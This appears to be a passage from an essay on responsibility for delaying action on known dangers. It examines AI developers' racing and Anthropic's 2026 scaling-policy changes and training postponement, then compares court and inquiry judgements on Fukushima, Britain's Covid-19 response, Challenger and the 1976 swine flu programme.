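A candid leader may still be blamed more than a silent one, because outsiders can prove what he knew by quoting him. Critics can reduce this unfairness by giving credit for early and specific warnings, as long as the credit doesn't cancel the blame for failing to act afterward. Legislators can do more by requiring every developer to test for the same dangers and disclose the results. California's SB 53 partly does this, since its disclosure rules apply to large developers whether or not their leaders have expressed worry.

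## Do competition and shared control excuse each decision-maker?

The chief executive who put off the monitor could say that his rivals would have kept training whatever he did. The minister who shelved the audit bill could say that making AI models safe is the companies' job. Heads of real companies and governments offered both excuses in 2026. Competition can excuse a company for not stopping alone, and nobody is to blame for not using a power they don't have. But each of these leaders could have taken less demanding safety measures, whatever the others did.

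### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The policy set triggers, conditions fixed in advance that oblige a decision-maker to act. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards. If the company could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

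Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The triggers had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. The results of a large laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported were still unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and it thought that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its own top standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible".

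Ambiguity is the weakest of these reasons. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards, so the policy still worked inside the company. But the uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for asking other companies and governments to act.

The argument from competition is stronger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic feared that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause.

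Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Under version 3.0, the company starts from a lower level of protection and will strengthen it if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but strong protection against theft by foreign states became a recommendation for the whole industry.

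Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still regretted losing a credible warning, because governments might act if a leading company stopped work over the danger. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends a release would attract much less attention.

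They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what rivals did, such as minimum spending on safety or a board vote before each major release. They argued that if the company believed only collective action would work, it should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei did so in June, when he proposed compulsory outside testing.

In November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The critics accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate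 Soares, who has long campaigned to stop the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, also signed, so the signatories can't all have wanted Anthropic to do the same thing.

The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, because Anthropic announced and explained it, though the company had let people overestimate the earlier promise. The charge of racing is harder to answer, because Anthropic does train some of the world's most capable models. However, Anthropic's defence depends on whether the world would be safer if it stopped and its rivals did not, which the statement does not address. The signatories' complaint about "safety branding" has force even if that defence succeeds, because a company that recruits staff and investors by promising to be more careful than its rivals can't excuse itself by saying that it is no worse than they are.

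### How much room does one company have?

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week postponement of pretraining. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

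The postponement looks a lot like what the old policy required. Anthropic decided that its alignment and security were not good enough for the next generation of models, and waited. No rival had promised to do the same, and nine months earlier Anthropic had argued that some commitments made sense only if other companies made them too. But Anthropic waited by choice, so it can change its mind more easily than if it had promised to wait.

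Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the decision, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, a chief executive who says that shareholders would never tolerate a short delay would have to explain why Anthropic's shares rose.

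Amodei put the American companies' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is between about a tenth and a quarter of it. Anthropic evidently thought it could give up that much of the lead. But its trial waiting period between models is less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to require. The difference roughly indicates how much more waiting the company thinks it can't do alone.

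Outsiders can't easily tell how much the postponement slowed Anthropic's work. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if Anthropic let them publish how it used its computers during the six weeks.

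The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay his company's stock market listing. A listing could make a longer pause harder next time because it brings in shareholders who may lose money if the company stops, though it doesn't make any model more dangerous.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

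According to the replaceability argument, an act makes little difference, and so is only slightly wrong, if somebody else would otherwise have done the same thing. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to take the job. He objected that this leaves out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, as opposed to what others do.

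George's case differs from Anthropic's even if Williams's objection is rejected. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the enthusiast out by accepting the job, but a new AI company doesn't take a rival's place. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each founder may have been right to expect to be more careful than the competition, but the result was four competitors where there might have been one.

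Amodei replies that a careful company improves the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits do this. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, which is not worth it if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

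RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic if the chance of a good outcome is 80% when it develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does. This is right if Anthropic is sure to develop it first and its presence doesn't make the others hurry. But suppose Anthropic is one of three companies equally likely to develop it first. If competition from Anthropic makes the other two rush, and the chance of a good outcome when one of them wins falls from 60% to below 50%, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race.

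Derek Parfit rejected an assumption behind many replaceability arguments, that an act's effects can make it wrong only if the act by itself makes things worse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. Parfit proposed that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid blaming uninvolved people, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

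AI companies that race one another fit this description if they could greatly reduce the danger by all slowing down. In that case, no single company can escape responsibility for the shared risk by pointing out that the risk would be almost as high without it. But each of Parfit's gunmen could hold his fire without making anything worse, whereas a careful developer may honestly believe that if it stopped, a careless one would take over and the danger would grow.

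Frank Jackson has argued that a group can act wrongly even when each member is doing the best they can, given what the others do. If all the cars on a crowded motorway are going too fast, everyone ought to slow down, but a driver who brakes alone may cause a crash. Each driver is therefore right not to brake suddenly, but one who could signal to the others and agree with them to slow down has no excuse for not trying.

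### Two developers

Suppose that only two developers matter, one careful and one careless. Stopping means advancing no further until adequate safeguards are ready.

| Who stops | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Only the careless developer | 9% |
| Only the careful developer | 11% |
| Both | 3% |

The careless developer should stop even though its rival won't. Stopping lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which reduces expected harm by 10 units if a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, as in the earlier examples. To justify continuing, the developer would need to show that stopping would deprive society of benefits greater than that.

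If the careful developer stops alone, the risk rises from 10% to 11%, so it has no duty to stop if its rival is certain to continue. It may have a duty if its example could persuade the rival or a government to act. Stopping first leads to a 3% risk if the rival follows and an 11% risk if not, so it is the better choice when the chance of being followed is above one in eight. For a developer that can restart after a few weeks, an even lower chance is enough, because it loses little if nobody follows. This is the strongest argument for postponements like Anthropic's.

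The conclusion depends on how dangerous the careless developer would be in the lead. If the risk with that developer alone in front were 20% instead of 11%, the careful one should stop first only if the chance that the other would follow was above about 59%. A company that uses competition as an excuse should therefore say roughly how much worse it expects its rivals to be, and why.

The developer should also explain how it knows it is the careful one. If both developers believe they are, both will continue and the risk will stay at 10%. A developer that gives itself only an even chance of being the careful one can expect stopping alone to make no difference to the risk on average, so even a slight chance that the other would also stop favors stopping. Companies are poor judges of their own virtue, which is another reason to let outsiders compare them.

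Both developers should offer to stop if the other does. If one offers and the other refuses, the risk stays at 10% and nobody loses anything. If the other accepts and keeps its word, the risk falls to 3%. So even if the careful developer is right not to stop alone, it can still be to blame for never making this offer.

The rival might accept the agreement and then cheat. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that companies would have an enormous incentive to break an agreement secretly, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. In the example, the careful developer is still better off with the agreement unless it thinks the chance of undetected cheating is above 87.5%. That threshold falls to about 41% if a cheating rival in the lead would raise the risk to 20%. The difficulty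 of checking is therefore a good reason to pay for inspectors before giving up on an agreement.

With more developers, a single one that stays out of an agreement could keep the risk high for everyone. Some treaties have dealt with this problem by taking effect only once enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound nobody until at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI company could likewise promise to stop at a stated level of capability once named rivals had made the same promise.

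Anthropic's offer is less definite. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it will strengthen its safeguards if other companies do, and will try to match a rival's better ones if the cost is similar. But a rival can't tell from this exactly what it would have to do to make Anthropic stop. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone can build AI safely. Only Anthropic can say when it has stopped believing this, and by then its rivals would presumably be close to building dangerous AI as well.

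### The companies and Washington

The company heads who endorsed a slower pace in September wanted government help because a law would bind all of them, so no company would fall behind by being careful. They also wanted it because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, replied that the companies should slow down by themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to ask for nothing in return, and that he preferred making companies pay for harm their products cause (product liability) to requiring government approval. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of government rules to protect a company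 from competition.

Sacks was right that no company needs permission to slow down, as Anthropic showed two months later. But in the two-developer example, one company acting alone changes the risk by one percentage point, while both acting together reduce it by seven, and that larger reduction may require government help. Sacks's suspicion of the companies' motives is also reasonable, since rules that are expensive to follow can keep smaller firms out. A limit on the most capable models would first restrict the companies that build them, though it might also protect their lead. Legislators can address these problems by exempting small developers and writing the rules themselves. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable, but he denies that liability is enough without regulation.

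Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also put the responsibility back on the companies. He said he always tells them, "You have a corporate responsibility to make sure your products are safe." Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026) describes interviews in which he added that the companies could halt at any time, disagreed about what the rules should be, and knew far more about AI than Congress. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026) relayed his hope, on the morning of the White House meeting that produced the accord, that the safeguards would be voluntary. He thought the companies would behave safely to reassure investors and customers.

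Johnson's best argument is that Congress had tried. A bipartisan House task force worked for most of 2024, and a Senate group published a 31-page statement of principles that May. Johnson said that advances in AI had since made much of this work obsolete, according to a transcript published by Turton (2026), in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*. This is a fair warning about detailed rules but a less persuasive argument against outside testing, because legislators can require a test without knowing how to design it, just as they require inspections of aircraft they couldn't build. Legislatures also don't usually wait for an industry to agree on how it should be regulated. After the meeting, Johnson promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but offered no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI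 execs feted at White House* (2026).

Anthropic and Johnson each treated the other side's inaction as a reason for their own. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, it cited slow government action. In September, Johnson cited the lack of agreement among companies to explain why Congress would not lead.

Trump's main reason was China. Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he told reporters in Ireland the US was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

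The argument about China applies the companies' excuse to countries. Its strongest version is that if America held back, a less careful government might take the lead, and America would then have less power to insist on safety anywhere. This is a serious objection to a long halt in one country, but not to measures that take little time, such as audits, or to a pause much shorter than the American lead. America can also negotiate with China. Amodei praised the White House for agreeing with China, during Xi Jinping's state visit in September, on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

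### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a government's decisions when so many people contribute to them. He was dissatisfied with blaming only the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, and with blaming the whole group, which can excuse every individual. He would ask whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that official. On this approach, several people can be fully responsible for the same failure.

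People tend to act as if sharing responsibility reduced it. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talked over an intercom from separate rooms, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Unlike the students, who were strangers with no special duties and couldn't see what the others were doing, Johnson and Amodei hold offices with known powers, and each could see on television that the other was waiting.

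Their powers also differ, which makes it easier to divide the blame than in Thompson's harder cases. Amodei decides when Anthropic trains a model, but can't bind OpenAI. Johnson can't make a model safer, but has more influence than anyone else over what the House votes on. Trump can negotiate with Beijing and sign or veto a bill. None of them can excuse himself by pointing to a measure that only someone else could take, because each is responsible for what he did with his own powers.

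Leaders are sometimes right to pass a decision on. For example, a company should not write the law that governs it, and a legislature should not manage a training run. But handing over a problem fulfills a duty only if the other party can deal with it and takes it on. In June Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Anyone who believes institutions are that slow has good reason to ask for a law early, but little reason to rely on getting it in time.

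### What competition does not excuse

Even if a developer is right not to stop alone, it still exposes the public to the danger and has duties it can meet without losing the race.

A company that would stop if others did should say so and disclose the risk. If competition is forcing it to accept more danger than it considers acceptable, voters and legislators need to know, because they are the people who can change the terms of competition. Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to include any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. A company may have to withhold details that would help a thief or a terrorist, but such details rarely make the company look bad.

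Offering verification is just as important, because a conditional pledge is worth little if nobody can check it. Anthropic offered it by letting in embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that evaluators can't force a company to do anything, but they can give rivals the assurance they need to make a matching promise, as long as the company lets them publish bad news.

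A company should also seek an agreement, and saying that it would welcome one is not enough. It should propose a specific measure and say which companies would have to join, who would check compliance, and when it wants an answer. If competition law might prevent the agreement, the company can publicly ask the authorities for permission. Rivals who ignore a definite offer then have to explain why.

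A company can't decently say it would be more careful if everyone had to be and then lobby against a rule that would require that. It may oppose a badly written bill, but it should then support a similarly strong alternative. Amodei says he publicly fought the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws with no federal law to replace them, and he wants future federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic's lobbying self-serving, which may be true of some of it, but a company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public. OpenAI's Greg Brockman is open to more direct criticism because he called for shared limits in November 2026 but in 2025 was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI.

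Governments have similar duties. A president who fears losing to China can propose terms to China and publish them. A Speaker who thinks Congress knows too little can fund the experts it lacks, and hold a vote on the audits while those experts work on the rest.

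## How have courts and inquiries judged leaders who put off acting on a known danger?

Leaders in many fields have been warned of a disaster and chosen to wait. When the disaster came, judges and official inquiries had to decide whether waiting was a reasonable mistake. Their conclusions differ partly because courts and inquiries answer different questions. A criminal court decides whether the evidence proves a particular person guilty, while a public inquiry investigates what went wrong and can criticise people without punishing them. Leaders who act at once can also be wrong, as American health officials were in 1976.

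### Fukushima

The main buildings of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, stood about 10 metres above sea level. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body forecast that an earthquake like the one that caused the great tsunami of 1896 could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. The body estimated the chance at about 20% within 30 years. Five months earlier, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method for calculating tsunami heights that assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima.

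After regulators ordered a safety review in 2006, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had an affiliate apply the engineers' method to the government's forecast. In spring 2008 the affiliate reported a possible wave of 15.707 metres at the southern edge of the site, according to the Supreme Court of Japan (2025).

TEPCO's engineers took this figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, on 10 June 2008, according to a Tokyo High Court judgment. It startled everyone who had not already seen it. A wall that kept the water out by itself would have to rise about 10 metres above ground that was already 10 metres high. The lead engineer admitted that nobody had given clear grounds for the forecast, but he said that scientists could not rule it out and that experts on the regulator's review panel would insist on it. Muto asked for details of the calculations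 and for a list of the permits that an offshore breakwater would need.

By early August Muto had decided that the Society of Civil Engineers should study the forecast and that Tepco would then build whatever defences were needed. He told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, that parts of the forecast were unclear. The study was still unfinished on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site. The flood cut power to the reactors' cooling systems, three cores melted and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, so state-appointed lawyers did, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. They blamed Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman for 13 injuries and 44 deaths, mostly among sick and elderly people who had to leave a local hospital.

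The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on 5 March 2025, by which time the chairman had died. The justices accepted the lower courts' view that the forecast did not convey a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres. The research body that made the forecast had offered little evidence for it, and nuclear regulators and local governments had not fully adopted it. In 2003 the body itself had graded the forecast's reliability C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

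The acquittals also depended on which safety measure the court was considering. The prosecution could not show that a sea wall or other works would have been ready by March 2011, so the only remaining option was to shut down the plant. The lower court reasoned that a shutdown is so serious that directors can be legally required to order one only if they could foresee the danger quite clearly, especially when their company has a legal duty to supply electricity. In 2008 TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced about 23% of the power its region used.

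Asking for stronger evidence before a more expensive measure is sensible. But when the rule is applied this way, the longer a defence takes to build, the harder it is to convict anybody for not starting it, because the court then considers only the drastic alternative.

Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the directors had neglected the simpler duty of telling the regulator. TEPCO kept the 15.7-metre estimate to itself for more than two years and ten months, until four days before the tsunami. If the government had known, it could have ordered new defences. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until it met the order. Kusano thought this might have left the reactors safely shut down when the wave arrived, though he was unsure how quickly the government would have acted. The charges did not include the failure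 to report, so the court could not convict anyone of it.

TEPCO's shareholders sued the directors separately, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen. The total included 1.615 trillion for decommissioning, 7.0834 trillion for compensating victims and 4.6226 trillion for decontamination. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the court considered the forecast reliable enough to oblige the directors to act. The court faulted TEPCO for leaving the plant unprotected during the study, when it could have made the main buildings watertight, but did not object to the study itself. A fifth director was not held liable because his failure began only in about July 2010, and new works started then might not have been ready in time.

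The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. It held that TEPCO should have respected the forecast, but that the forecast was not strong enough to create a legal duty to start building quickly. The court did not consider the forecast "pressing data", in the words of MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). It also noted that government disaster officials had doubted the forecast in 2002. They feared it could not justify heavy spending and persuaded its makers to add a warning about the limited data. The shareholders said they would appeal.

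The two civil courts considered the same forecast, and neither needed proof to the criminal standard. They differed over what makes a warning credible. The District Court found it enough that an official panel of experts had reached a considered view. The High Court gave more weight to whether the rest of the profession and the government had accepted that view.

Courts had already disagreed about the same forecast in evacuees' lawsuits against the state. The Sendai High Court held the government liable in September 2020, but four months later the Tokyo High Court found that the government could not have foreseen the tsunami (Jiji Press, *Tokyo High Court Denies State Responsibility over N-Disaster*, 2021). In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three votes to one, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. The majority reasoned that a wall designed for the forecast tsunami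 would probably have failed against the real one, which was much larger, and they did not decide whether the forecast was credible.

The criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda found the 2025 acquittals predictable from earlier negligence cases (Maeda, 2025, in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*). The acquittals may be good criminal law, since prison is a harsh punishment for a disputed judgement about earthquakes. The reasoning is less satisfactory as a guide to what careful directors should do, because the court counted the regulators' lack of alarm in the directors' favour even though the regulators did not see the 15.7-metre figure until four days before the tsunami.

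### Britain and Covid-19

The World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and England confirmed its first cases the next day. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry later called February "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month, and that work slowed during the school half-term holiday.

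On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and to isolate if they had symptoms. It did not order a lockdown until 23 March. Some ministers and advisers had feared that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. Testing was also so limited that the government did not know how far the virus had spread. Infections were probably doubling every three or four days, so they could grow three- to fivefold in a week.

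Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in November 2025 that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She found a "serious failure" to "appreciate the level of risk" (RNZ, 2025), but accepted that politicians and officials had been under "extreme pressure" (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

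According to North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict*, Hallett thought the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, but also that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if milder restrictions had begun before 16 March. On this view, the early delay was harmful partly because it used up the time in which milder measures could have worked. The inquiry also found that lockdown itself did lasting harm, especially to children.

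The inquiry's best-known figure is that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) puts this at 48% of deaths in the first wave, up to July. The figure matches a model that Imperial College London researchers published in 2021, which put first-wave deaths at 48,600 and estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut them to 25,600. The range for that estimate, which news reports mostly left out, was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

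Some statisticians doubt the model, which credits the compulsory lockdown with bringing infections down. Simon Wood of the University of Edinburgh worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that new fatal infections had probably started to fall before 23 March. If he is right, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already done much to reduce infections, and a compulsory lockdown a week earlier would have saved fewer lives than the model implies. Wood's result is a much weaker defence of the government's delay before 16 March, because if advice was enough to make infections fall, giving it earlier would have saved lives with much less disruption than a lockdown.

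The figure also covers only the period up to July 2020. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have protected that spring might have caught the virus the following winter, though others would have avoided it until they could be vaccinated. The inquiry's criticism of how ministers acted in February does not depend on any of these numbers, because ministers could have prepared for an epidemic without knowing exactly how many people it would kill.

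### Challenger

Rubber seals kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. From December 1982, NASA classed the seals as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, the seals were at about 53°F (12°C) and soot got past them. That July, after more damage, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row while engineers studied the joint.

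On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather due overnight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint. NASA staff asked him to quantify the danger, but he couldn't, and somebody pointed out that soot had also escaped on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved. One NASA manager called the company's advice appalling but said he would not launch against it.

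Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company withdrew its objection. Lund told the commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready before. *40 years after Challenger*, from The Public's Radio, quotes another Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, as saying that such proof is impossible because "you have to show that it's going to fail".

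*Challenger* broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board. One joint had failed, but the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the other five had held in the same cold. The cold therefore did not make a seal certain to fail. The engineers were right that the risk was unacceptable, but they could not have proved that the launch would end in disaster.

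The commission called the decision to launch flawed and blamed the way NASA made it. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects office at NASA's Marshall centre, had chosen not to tell more senior officials about Thiokol's objection, and those officials did not know about the six waivers either. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known everything. William Lucas, the head of the Marshall centre, said the "reporting chain" had not required him to pass the concerns on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

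In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that managers had suppressed a clear warning. She argued that NASA's staff had mostly followed their own rules, and that each time a flight came back with damaged seals, they accepted a little more damage as normal. If she is right, the most important failures happened in 1985, when each waiver made the next one easier, and not on the night before the launch.

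Postponing the launch would have been a small burden compared with closing a nuclear plant. The engineers only wanted to wait for warmer weather, although Mulloy complained that under their temperature limit the shuttle might not fly until April.

### Swine flu

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists at the time believed that major epidemics occurred roughly every 11 years, which made one due in 1977, and that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years. Every new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, these beliefs persuaded officials that they had to act before the next flu season.

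David Sencer, director of what was then the Center for Disease Control (CDC), set out four options, from leaving everything to the drug companies to a government programme for the whole population. One of his advisers suggested another option, making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Sencer and a few colleagues rejected this during a break in a meeting, because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. In 1957 an epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine doses were in use. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. He said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution".

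The programme's price of $135 million was modest. Estimates at the time put the cost of the 1968 pandemic to the United States at $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

British researchers soon gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. Tests on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. Officials reconsidered the vaccination programme but went ahead, and more than 40 million people had the vaccine. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. The disorder affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The CDC suspended the programme, and the pandemic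 never came. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

The incoming health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors to find out what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for being too confident in theories built on meagre evidence. They also thought the officials had decided more than they needed to in March and had made no plans for changing course. The government had to order the vaccine early, but it could have waited until the autumn to decide whether to use it. Congress's auditors recommended setting dates in advance for formally reviewing any programme that starts with so little data.

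Stoto (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle and Emerging Biological Risks*, sees the episode as an example of how health officials tend to take either full action or none, when they could take an intermediate step and adjust it as they learn more. Sencer continued to defend the programme. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argued that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. That is a good defence of ordering the vaccine, but a weaker one of starting vaccinations in October, when there had been no outbreak since Fort Dix.

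### Warnings that came to nothing

Three of these four cases are famous because the warning proved right. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the best-known collection of such cases, also consists of cases where the warning proved right. The European Environment Agency (EEA) first published it in 2001, with 14 histories of hazards where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency drew 12 lessons, one of which was to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern. The editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

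The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to fill this gap. In its chapter on false alarms, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a danger that did not exist. They agreed that only four were false alarms: swine flu, the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did little damage when it returned. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and the evidence on another third to be still unsettled. They concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

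The count cannot support such a broad conclusion. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if the government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists had at least "high confidence" that it did not exist. Scientists can rarely be that sure something is harmless, so many mistaken precautions could remain "unsettled" for decades. In a related objection, Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria in an earlier version of the study classed some very uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as proof of cause.

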